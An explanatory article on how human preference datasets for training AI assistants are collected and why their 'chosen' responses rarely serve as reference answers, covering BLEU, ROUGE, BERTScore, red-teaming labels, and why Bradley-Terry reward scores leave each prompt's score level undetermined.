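# Why human preference datasets for instruction tuning are poorly suited to reference-based evaluation

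## Preference data and reference answers: the two things being compared

A human preference dataset records which of two or more responses to the same prompt a person preferred. Companies and research groups that build AI assistants collect these judgments to train the language models that write the responses. Each entry, or preference record, contains a prompt, the responses and the annotator's judgment. The response the annotator ranked first is the preferred response, often labeled "chosen" in data files, and any other is a rejected response.

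Reference-based evaluation scores a model's response to a prompt by comparing it with a reference answer, which is an answer to the same prompt that someone has accepted in advance as correct or good. Reference-free evaluation uses only the prompt and the response.

Each record in a preference dataset pairs a prompt with a response that a person picked, but that response usually can't serve as a reference answer. This is largely because of what developers wanted the data for.

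### How developers train an assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At that point it continues text, so it may well follow a user's question with more questions. Instruction tuning is the further training that gets it to answer. Strictly, the term covers only the first stage below, though people often use it for the whole sequence.

The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps. First, the contractors wrote demonstrations, which are answers that show how a prompt should be answered, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. This supervised dataset had about 13,000 prompts. Second, the team sampled several outputs from its own models for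 each of about 33,000 prompts and had the contractors rank them. It used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score meant to predict what the contractors would prefer. Third, the assistant responded to 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant toward higher scores.

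In the second step, the contractors ranked whatever the models produced and wrote no answers themselves. Most of those outputs came from models that had been through only the supervised step.

A later family of methods drops the separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the assistant directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that this works because there is a direct mathematical mapping between a reward model and the assistant that would be optimal under it. The change makes little difference for evaluation, because the training signal is still the contrast between two responses, which can be informative even if neither response is good.

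### Why developers collect comparisons

One reason is that comparing outputs takes labelers less time than writing demonstrations. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) timed their labelers on passages from books. Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then another 4 to write a summary or 1.5 to choose the better of two machine-written summaries. A demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes and a comparison 4. When labelers read a passage once and compared three summaries of it in pairs, the team estimated 2.3 minutes per comparison and measured 1.8.

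The same paper points out that a comparison yields less than one bit of information, while a demonstration can potentially yield thousands. Comparisons still proved worthwhile for training. But they are cheap to collect partly because the annotator never has to write a good answer, or even know one, and that is a reason for caution in using them for evaluation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core intuition for why preference data works: people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

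The other reason is that many prompts have no single right answer. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks which is better, a question no answer key could settle. He argues that developers use preferences when they can't judge answers by correctness. When they can, as in mathematics or programming, they can train on correctness directly. Wang and colleagues describe training in which the reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests.

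Contractors labeled 45.6% of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model as requests for generated text such as a story, 11.2% as brainstorming and 8.4% as chat. Classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text, where one would most expect a checkable answer, made up 8% together. So this preference dataset was concentrated in the categories where reference answers are hardest to obtain. Developers also build some preference pairs automatically, for instance by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. The preferred response in such a pair is correct by construction, but the judgment comes from a checker rather than a human preference.

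*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that good references for complex, open-ended tasks can cost even more than preference judgments, so adding them to a preference dataset afterwards can be expensive. The team used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers. The data had prompts, pairs of outputs and votes, but no ground-truth responses, so the team had other language models write some.

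### How reference-based scores work

The simplest reference-based score is an exact match, which suits a question whose answer is a date or a name. Longer answers need a measure of closeness, and the best known one comes from machine translation. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, began from the difficulty that any text has many correct translations, which differ in the choice and order of words. His proposal was to collect one or more professional translations and to treat a machine translation as better the closer it comes to them. The metric, BLEU, measures closeness by counting n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, usually for n from 1 to 4:

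BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

Here pₙ is the n-gram precision, the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in a reference. The weights w are normally ¼ each, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of the four precisions. An n-gram is counted only as many times as it occurs in a single reference, so repeating a matching word doesn't help. The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 when c is greater than r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the number of words in the response and r is the number in the reference closest to it in length. The penalty is needed because a response of only a few words, all likely to appear in a reference, could reach a precision of 1.

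Suppose the prompt is "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence", the reference answer is "Air scatters blue light more than red light", and a model responds "Air scatters blue light more strongly". Five of the response's six words match the reference, as do four of its five word pairs, three of its four three-word sequences and two of its three four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these shares is 0.76. The response has six words and the reference has eight, so the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 8/6), or 0.72, and the BLEU score is 0.54.

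ROUGE turns the question round. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, designed it for summaries, where leaving something out is a typical fault, and it compares a machine's summary with "ideal" ones that people wrote. In its basic form it is n-gram recall:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that the response also contains) / (all n-grams of the reference)

The response about the sky contains five of the reference's eight words, counting "light" once, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.63. If another model gets the physics backwards and responds "Air scatters red light more than blue light", its response contains every word of the reference and its ROUGE-1 is 1. Its BLEU is 0 without smoothing, because no run of four words matches the reference. Smoothing is a common adjustment that keeps one zero count from making the whole score 0.

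Both metrics treat a synonym as a miss. BERTScore softens this by comparing meanings, or at least a language model's representation of them. The model turns each word (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. For reference words x and response words y, with cosine similarity as the measure of how alike two embeddings are:

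Recall = average over all x of the highest cosine(x, y)

Precision = average over all y of the highest cosine(x, y)

BERTScore = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

"Deflects" would then earn partial credit against "scatters", where BLEU and ROUGE would give it none.

An evaluator can also use an LLM judge instead of a formula. This is a language model prompted to score a response or pick the better of two. Given the prompt, the response and the reference answer, the judge returns a grade. It can in principle detect that swapping "red" and "blue" makes the sentence false. A judge can also work without a reference. A widely used judge prompt, reproduced in Lambert's *Lecture 2*, contains only the user's question, two responses and an instruction to choose A, B or a tie. This is reference-free evaluation, and adding a reference answer to the prompt makes it reference-based.

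None of these methods tests the reference answer. Papineni acknowledged that BLEU works as a measure of quality on the assumption that the reference translations are fluent and faithful.

### Four texts for one prompt

Much of the confusion about preference data comes from treating any answer that looks good as a reference answer. A single prompt can have four different texts attached to it, which differ in what someone did with each one. The examples below are invented.

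| Text | Example for "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence" | What somebody did |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | "Sunlight contains every color, and the air spreads the blue part across the whole sky." | A labeler wrote it to show a model how to respond. |
| Preferred response | "The sky is blue because of how light interacts with the air." | An annotator liked it better than "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea." |
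| Baseline response | "It is blue because of the atmosphere." | An evaluator fixed it as the opponent for every new model. |
| Reference answer | "Air scatters blue light more than red light." | Someone who knows the physics accepted it before any scoring began. |

The preferred response in the table is vague, and it won because the alternative was wrong. In his lecture, Lambert uses the same prompt with a different pair, where the preferred response names Rayleigh scattering and explains it properly, and the rejected one is vague in much the same way as the table's preferred response. So nearly the same sentence can be rejected in one record and preferred in another, depending on the response it is compared with. Lambert writes in his textbook that the chosen answer is often not a "globally correct" one and that sometimes every response shown is incorrect, though a model can still learn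 from such a pair.

A demonstration has a better claim to being a reference answer, since a person at least tried to write a good one. Wang and colleagues even call the response in supervised training data "golden". But the human-written answer isn't always the best one available. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers preferred the assistant to human writers 56% of the time. The margin is narrow, and Bai and colleagues called the writer comparisons somewhat inconsistent with their other rankings, but the result is enough to show that an evaluator has to check a demonstration before using it as a reference answer. Human-written demonstrations have also become rarer. Lambert's lecture describes supervised datasets of around 10,000 human-written samples as the early state of the art, and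 large sets of model-written answers, filtered for quality, as current practice.

The baseline response is perhaps the easiest to mistake for a standard, because so many published scores are measured against one. Ouyang and colleagues reported how often labelers preferred each model's output to that of a fixed baseline, a large model trained only on demonstrations. InstructGPT won 73.4% of those comparisons. Versions of GPT-3 trained on two public collections of language tasks, T0 and FLAN, won 26.8% and 29.8%. This ranking is informative even if the baseline was mediocre, since all the models were compared with the same one and a person judged each comparison on its merits. A mediocre reference answer distorts scores far more, because responses are scored on how closely they match it, and one that improves on it by departing from it loses points.

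### What a reference answer must satisfy

Three conditions follow from the way these scores work.

The reference answer has to be good in absolute terms, not just better than some other text, because the evaluator will treat its content as what a response should contain. The vague sentence about light and air isn't good enough to be a reference, no matter what it was preferred to.

A reference answer also has to cover what makes an answer to the prompt acceptable. If the prompt asks why the sky is blue, one sentence comes close, since any acceptable answer must mention that air scatters blue light more than red. But an example prompt from Ouyang and colleagues asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and a good list of five leaves out nearly all the other ideas that would have worked as well. Papineni's solution for translation was to allow several references. Chang and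 colleagues raise another problem, which adding ideas to the list wouldn't solve. An assistant's response has to be helpful, harmless and factual at once, and a single reference may not capture all of that.

Finally, responses closer to the reference answer must generally be better. This has to be tested empirically, and Papineni did so by having people judge a mixture of human and machine translations. BLEU's correlation with their judgments was 0.99 for Chinese to English and 0.98 for Arabic to English. Translation is a favorable case, though, because the source text determines most of what a good output must contain, while a request for career advice determines very little. Whether the condition holds also depends on the metric. The sentence with red and blue swapped gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score even though nothing is wrong with the reference answer.

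## What a preference record contains and leaves out

Whether a preferred response can meet these conditions depends a good deal on how people made the record. One of the fullest public accounts of that process covers the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in 2022. Researchers still use this data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it "a standard benchmark for alignment research" and takes about 71,000 training comparisons from it.

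### From a message to a record

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai and colleagues, describes the procedure. A crowdworker wrote the assistant a message, which could be a question, a request for advice or any other text-only task. The interface returned two responses, either from one model or from two different ones. The worker picked the more helpful and honest response using a row of buttons that also recorded the strength of the preference. The conversation continued from the chosen response, and the worker wrote another message and compared two more responses. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

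The team largely let workers decide what counted as helpful. It selected them by spot-checking their writing, on the theory that people who wrote well and started interesting conversations would also judge responses well. It didn't filter workers by the quality of their labels.

The models behind the interface changed as the project went on, so the data comes in three tranches:

| Tranche | Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
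|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model with 52 billion parameters, trained to behave as if its prompt contained sample conversations with a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with a reward model selecting from a batch of candidates, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained by reinforcement learning on the preferences collected so far, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

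More than half of the 162,000 comparisons are between responses from a model that had not been trained on human preferences. The later tranches are probably better, since the scores from Anthropic's own reward models indicate that the online data greatly improved the dataset and added responses at the top of the quality range. An evaluator who wants reference answers would benefit from knowing which tranche a record belongs to.

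Workers expressed their preference on what Lambert describes as an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison with the weakest available preference and treated the rest as binary and equal in weight, so a strongly preferred response has the same label as a slightly preferred one.

Workers were instructed to press a button near the middle of the row if two responses were equally helpful or equally unhelpful, and especially if both had serious problems. A discarded vote could therefore have come from a pair of excellent responses or a pair of terrible ones. Dropping the weakest preferences was sensible for training a reward model, which learns little from a near tie. The effect on evaluation is mixed, because this presumably removed some of the worst pairs along with some in which either response would have made a decent reference answer.

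### The harmlessness labels

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. In the red-teaming task, workers tried to make the assistant say harmful things, and at each turn they picked the *more* harmful of the two responses.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, give two reasons for this design. Showing two responses doubled a worker's chances of catching harmful behavior in each attempt, and the worker's choices produced labeled pairs for training. Because the conversation continued from the response the worker picked, it tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues wanted workers to be able to exploit the model fully, but came to believe the design had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommended that others have users pick the better response.

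A reward model has to give harmful responses low scores, so Ganguli and colleagues trained theirs to predict which response the workers found *less* harmful. The published labels follow the same convention, so "chosen" in a harmlessness record marks the less harmful response, which is the one the worker did not pick.

It is easy to misreport how workers chose between responses. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), for example, describes them as choosing the more harmless response of each pair. This description implies the same labels but misstates how the workers produced them.

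Training results support this reading of the labels. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train three small models on the helpfulness data alone and then on the full dataset. Including the harmlessness data raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 0.08% to 61% for GPT-2 Large, from 1.4% to 44% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 1% to 63% for OPT 2.7B. If "chosen" had meant "more harmful", training would probably have made the models more compliant. *SEAL* (2024) offers weaker support, classifying 94% of chosen entries and 90% of rejected ones as harmless. Those figures pool the two halves of the dataset, so they can't confirm what the labels mean in the harmlessness half alone.

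The orientation matters when looking for reference answers because no worker endorsed the chosen response in a harmlessness record. Workers were looking for the worst response, and the one they passed over was labeled chosen. Chehbouni and colleagues annotated about 4,200 conversations that ended in such responses. In 11.8%, the assistant declined for safety reasons or helpfully explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, it was harmless only because it failed to answer properly, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were labeled chosen only because the alternative was worse.

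### Rankings of more than two responses

An annotator can also rank several responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine responses to each prompt, to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of K responses implies an order for every possible pair, and the number of pairs is

K(K − 1)/2

which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The pairs are not independent judgments, since they all come from one person sorting one set of texts. When the team shuffled them together as separate training examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example.

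Splitting a ranking into pairs also changes what "chosen" means. Suppose a labeler ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst. This gives the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD, with the winner written first. A wins three times, B twice and C once, so C appears as a chosen response although the labeler ranked it second worst. In a ranking of K responses, the one in position r wins K − r pairs. The top response therefore wins only K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, a share of 2/K, which is half the pairs for four responses and 22% for nine.

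Someone who takes the chosen response from every pair in such a file could therefore end up with mostly responses that lose in other pairs. To avoid this, they would have to regroup the pairs by prompt and keep only the response that never loses.

An older design, used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), avoids the problem by having labelers pick the best of four outputs without ordering the rest. Each choice gives three pairs with the same winner. The paper also acknowledges that its queries "do not have unambiguous ground truth", especially when the outputs are similar.

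### What later datasets added

Later projects gave annotators more ways to express a judgment. On Chatbot Arena, a public voting website, users type any prompt and compare the answers of two anonymous models. If they can't pick a winner, they can press "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons instead of scores because so many different people would struggle to apply one grading standard consistently. The site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024.

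NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use paid annotators and contain much more detail in each record. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response from one to five on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose one of six grades of preference, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, and wrote down their reasons. Annotators could not mark a tie, because the team wanted them to look harder at small differences. They were told to declare neither response valid when both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless.

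At least three people judged most pairs. The team averaged the three closest judgments and rounded the result. It excluded the 10% of pairs for which even these three judgments differed widely. It also excluded another 22% whose average rounded to zero, as when two annotators found the first response slightly better and one found the second slightly better. This left 7,118 pairs.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same procedure to 40,476 samples. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and those judging science and programming tasks needed a relevant degree or work experience. Lambert calls the HelpSteer series the largest recent release of human preference data for language models.

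Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, went beyond comparisons in a companion dataset by having annotators write two to ten sentences of feedback on each response. The feedback began with a verdict on a five-step scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Other annotators then used it to edit 14,461 of the responses.

| Dataset | What an annotator could record | What the developers left out |
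|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | The better response (in red teaming, the more harmful one) and the strength of the preference | Comparisons at the weakest strength; the strength of the rest, when training |
| Chatbot Arena | A winner, a tie, or "both are bad" | Conversations that reveal a model's identity |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Five ratings per response, a graded preference or "neither response is valid", and reasons | "Neither" votes, wide disagreements and averages of zero |
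| HelpSteer3-Preference | A graded preference or "neither response is valid", and a reason of 10 to 50 words | Samples with even one "neither" vote and wide disagreements; averages of zero only when training |
| HelpSteer3 | Written feedback with a verdict, and an edited response | Edits of responses that most annotators found perfectly helpful or not helpful |

A preference record also may not contain a human judgment. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a preference dataset into instructions, response pairs and annotations, and reports that people produced all three for the early datasets, while newer ones automate the work. In UltraFeedback, for example, a pool of language models wrote the responses and GPT-4 judged them. A "chosen" label in a recent dataset may therefore reflect a model's score, so an evaluator who wants human preferences has to check how the labels were produced.

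### Why later turns depend on earlier ones

A conversation in Anthropic's data continues after each choice, so one conversation becomes several records. The prompt in the third record contains everything up to the third choice, including two earlier responses by Anthropic's model. In a conversation with four comparisons, the last three depend on text that an earlier model wrote.

This is a problem for evaluation. Suppose a user asks what to cook with a can of chickpeas. The assistant suggests a curry, the user asks how long that takes, and the preferred response is "About 40 minutes". To use this response as a reference answer, an evaluator can give a new model the whole conversation and have it answer only the last question. The new model has to continue from a suggestion it didn't make. If the curry was a bad idea, a good model might point this out, which would make its response less similar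 to the reference.

Alternatively, the evaluator can let the new model respond from the start. If it suggests hummus, the right answer to the follow-up question is perhaps ten minutes, and the old reference answer would be wrong, although it was correct in its own conversation. Even the user's question may stop making sense, because a person wrote it in reply to a different response.

The problem is worse in the red-teaming data, because the earlier responses are the ones workers picked as more harmful. A model tested on a late turn may have to continue a conversation in which the assistant has already helped plan a theft. The best response may then be to retract what the assistant said earlier, which is a strange requirement for a reference answer meant for ordinary use.

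HelpSteer3-Preference has a subtler mismatch between the user's messages and the assistant turns they follow. Its prompts come from real conversations between users and ChatGPT, but Wang and colleagues had other models rewrite the intermediate assistant turns to keep ChatGPT text out of the dataset. Annotators saw only the new versions and judged only the last response. The user's follow-up messages, however, were replies to ChatGPT. For example, a user may ask the assistant to expand on its third point when the new response has only two.

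A Chatbot Arena vote may reflect several exchanges with each model rather than a single response, because users who can't decide after one answer may keep chatting until they can. This affects a minority of the data, as Chiang and colleagues report an average of 1.3 turns per conversation. The simplest precaution for all these datasets is to take reference answers only from first turns, though this leaves long conversations untested.

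### What is missing for scoring

Most obviously, a preference record lacks a verified answer, because no one making it has to establish what a correct response would be. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. NVIDIA's annotators could search the internet, which should make them less likely to prefer a false response to a true one. But when both responses contain the same mistake, an annotator who notices it can only choose between them or reject both, and the record has no field for the right answer.

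Records also lack criteria for what a good response to the particular prompt should contain. Annotators work from instructions, but these apply to all prompts and can change. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A very useful response that invents a detail might win under the first instructions and lose under the second. With only the pair and the label, an evaluator can't tell which standard the winner met.

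Ratings on fixed attributes help somewhat, but as Wang and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer3*, a low correctness score on a response of several thousand words doesn't show where the mistakes are. Written reasons are more specific, but annotators write them to explain a preference, so they concentrate on the differences between two responses. If one recipe gives a cooking time and the other doesn't, the annotator will probably mention it. If both leave out the oven temperature, the annotator has no reason to mention it, even though a rubric for the prompt should include it.

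Finally, a scorer needs a statement that a response is acceptable, which a preference alone never provides. The "both are bad" and "neither response is valid" options come closest, but they only reject responses. A record without such a vote shows only that annotators thought it worthwhile to pick a winner. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings and HelpSteer3's verdicts do judge individual responses, and an evaluator could start by keeping only those at the top of the scales. The rating would then qualify a response as a candidate reference, and the evaluator could ignore the comparison.

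### Datasets with human-written responses

People wrote some of the responses in these datasets. For OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset from 2023, volunteers wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's replies, then ranked alternative replies to the same message. Chiang and colleagues list it as having about 66,000 conversations by 13,500 users in 35 languages. The summarization data that Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2020 includes both human-written and machine-written summaries, so in some comparisons a person wrote the preferred response.

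The Stanford Human Preferences dataset consists of questions and instructions posted on Reddit and the comments people wrote in reply. Its preferences come from votes on those comments, not from annotators' comparisons. As *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, one comment counts as preferred to another if it received more votes and had not been visible for longer, which prevents older comments from being preferred just because they had more time to collect votes.

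Like demonstrations, these responses are better candidates for reference answers because people wrote them, but an evaluator still has to check them. The top reply in an OpenAssistant ranking is the best of what a few volunteers wrote, and Reddit users can upvote a joke as readily as an accurate explanation.

Edited responses mix human and machine writing. During the online phase of Anthropic's project, some workers could rewrite one of the two responses. The team assumed the edit was better and recorded it as the winner over the original, replacing the comparison between the two model responses. This affected less than 10% of the online data, or fewer than about 2,200 comparisons. HelpSteer3 has far more edits, and they are a plausible starting point for reference answers. But its editors worked only on middling responses, because Wang and colleagues found that a perfectly helpful response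 left nothing to improve and an unhelpful one needed rewriting from scratch. The dataset is therefore least likely to contain edits for prompts on which the models failed completely, where an evaluator most needs a person to supply the answer.

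## What a ranking says about how good a response is

Preference data doesn't record whether a response is acceptable, and adding more comparisons doesn't fix this. If someone replaced every response to a prompt with a worse one but kept the order the same, annotators would make the same choices and the records would have the same labels. The statistical model behind most reward models makes this problem precise and shows which extra data would solve it.

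### From comparisons to scores

The canonical reward model, as Lambert describes it, derives from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. This assumes that each response has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A response three times as strong as its opponent therefore wins 75% of the time. Reward models use the logarithm of the strength, r = log p, which can take any value. The formula then becomes

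P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to longer rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of the remainder, and so on. For three responses,

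P(A, then B, then C) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)) × exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + exp(r_C))

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the two factors are 0.67 and 0.73, so this order has a probability of 0.49. With only two responses, the single factor is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The gap between two responses' scores measures how consistently people prefer one, not how much better it is. Suppose two responses are identical except that one misspells the user's name. If 99% of people pick the one that spells it correctly, the gap is 4.6, although the difference in quality is small.

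Sometimes no set of scores fits the choices exactly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tests for this by converting each win probability P into log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), and adding them up around a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Exact scores exist only if every such sum is zero. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C equally often, A has to beat C 88% of the time for exact scores to exist. When they do exist, they are unique up to an additive constant. This is a problem for evaluation because adding the same number to every score leaves the win probabilities unchanged, so they can't determine how good any one response is.

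### Why the level stays open

Take any scores r(x, y) for responses y to prompts x. Add a number c(x) that can differ between prompts but is the same for every response to one prompt. The difference in the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

so no probability changes. In the Plackett-Luce formula, every exponential gains the same factor, exp(c(x)), which cancels between the top and bottom of each fraction. Rankings of responses to the same prompt therefore give no reason to choose one value of c(x) over another, no matter how many people contribute.

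Suppose one user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and both responses describe methods that work. Another asks which bus goes from the station to the hospital, and both responses invent a route. A reward model might assign these scores:

| | Wine stain | Bus route | Bus route, with 5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Second response | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| Chance that people prefer the first | 73% | 73% | 73% |
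| Responses above a pass mark of 0 | Both | Neither | Both |

The scores in the first two columns match the quality of the responses, but the comparisons don't require this. The third column fits the same choices equally well, and so would scores that put the useless pair far above the good one.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state the result formally in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and show that equivalent functions imply the same distribution of preferences. They describe this as a well-known "under-specification issue", but it is harmless for training because equivalent functions also lead to the same optimal assistant under the usual objective. DPO can therefore use whichever equivalent function is most convenient. Its implicit score is proportional to the logarithm of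 the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. A positive score therefore means that training made the response more likely, which can happen to a bad response if the alternatives were worse.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask more generally which reward functions remain consistent with a data source even with infinite data. A source is good enough for a given use if all of those functions lead to the same result. By this standard, comparisons are good enough for choosing the better of two responses to one prompt, but not for deciding whether either is acceptable.

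In their setting, an agent moves through a sequence of states and collects rewards, while a person compares its runs. If the person compares only complete runs, the comparisons determine every run's total reward up to a single shared constant. If the person can also compare fragments, including an empty one, the constant is known too, because an empty fragment earns exactly zero. Preference datasets have no counterpart to the empty fragment. Each comparison is also between responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown constant.

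Comparing responses to different prompts would show how these constants relate to each other. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for such comparisons in training reward models, but they would only partly help with evaluation. An annotator might agree that the advice about wine is better than the invented bus route. Even if such comparisons linked the whole dataset, though, one constant would remain unknown, and every response could still be too poor to use as a reference.

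Skalse and colleagues' analysis also implies that noisy annotators can be more informative than perfect ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rate at which people disagree shows how far apart two scores are, while the choices of an annotator who never makes a mistake show only which score is higher.

### Pass marks and averages

Keeping only the preferred responses that score above a fixed pass mark does not reliably turn a preference dataset into a set of reference answers. As the table shows, adding 5 to the scores for one prompt can change the result from rejecting both responses to accepting both, with no change in the evidence. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) also rejects a fixed threshold, because reward scales vary dramatically across prompts. It sets the threshold for each prompt at a percentile of the scores that the model's own responses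 receive. This is sensible for deciding when to stop generating responses, but it only compares a response with others from the same model. The response at the 90th percentile will still contain an invented bus route if the model invents one every time.

An evaluator can compare two models' average scores on the same prompts, because c(x) affects both models equally. Suppose one model writes the first response to each prompt in the example and another writes the second. Their average scores are −0.5 and −1.5. Adding 5 to the scores for the bus prompt changes the averages to 2 and 1, but the difference is still 1. However, the evaluator can't interpret either average by itself. A higher average on household advice than on local transport also doesn't reliably show that a model is better at household advice, since the two sets of prompts have different constants.

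Even the comparison of two models becomes unreliable if the evaluator applies a nonlinear transformation to the scores before averaging, for example by counting how many exceed zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any such transformation is sensitive to the unknown constant.

Developers sometimes set the zero point by convention. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects normalized rewards to average zero over the dataset. This is harmless, but how good a response with a score of zero is then depends on which responses the dataset contains.

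### Do reward models give usable scores anyway?

The derivation above allows any c(x), while a real reward model has to use the same parameters for every prompt. A feature that helps responses win on many prompts, such as answering the user's question, will probably raise scores in general. The level of a score could then be informative even though the training objective doesn't require it to be. This is a serious objection, and it needs empirical testing.

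The calibration results in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* show how well reward model scores predict which of two responses people prefer. Bai and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by the difference between their scores and checked how often crowdworkers had preferred the higher-scoring one. The model trained only on helpfulness data followed the Bradley-Terry prediction very closely, and the one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt would not change these results, so they can't show that a score measures how good a response is on its own. The researchers also write that the scores "are not directly meaningful", and they added an offset to give different reward models equal average scores before comparing them above a threshold.

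Another of their tests is better evidence for the objection. They scored the AI's first messages in a few thousand conversations that other researchers had labeled as harmful or not, and the harmful ones received significantly lower scores. These messages came from different conversations, so the scores must have been at least somewhat comparable across prompts.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) test this directly in *Poolwise*. They took 378 prompts from the first HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored all 1,512 responses, and they kept the top 30% by each model's score. These had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection.

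They then removed the level by generating twelve other responses to each prompt and subtracting their average score from the scores of the four rated responses. This preserved every ranking within a prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for a model trained on pairwise preferences, so the useful information about levels wasn't confined to models trained on ratings. The objection is therefore partly right, because raw scores can help an evaluator find better responses across prompts.

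Reward models' scores are much less reliable when used with a fixed pass mark. A threshold that kept 30% of responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% of responses to the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2. Some of this increase could reflect better responses in HelpSteer2, since the two datasets differ in where their responses came from as well as in who rated them and how. Better responses would not so easily explain why differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the reward models' scores in HelpSteer2 but roughly none of the variation in human ratings. The models scored responses to some prompts much higher than responses to others, and the human ratings showed no such pattern.

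Testing a reward model on preference pairs wouldn't reveal this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that its accuracy on pairs is the same for any c(x), so a model can agree closely with human preferences even when the levels of its scores are completely wrong. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model more generally as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

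### Ratings

The most direct remedy is to have people rate responses on an absolute scale. In principle, one rated response per prompt would be enough to place the others, because the comparisons already give the gaps between responses. However, the evaluator would also have to convert those gaps from score units into rating points.

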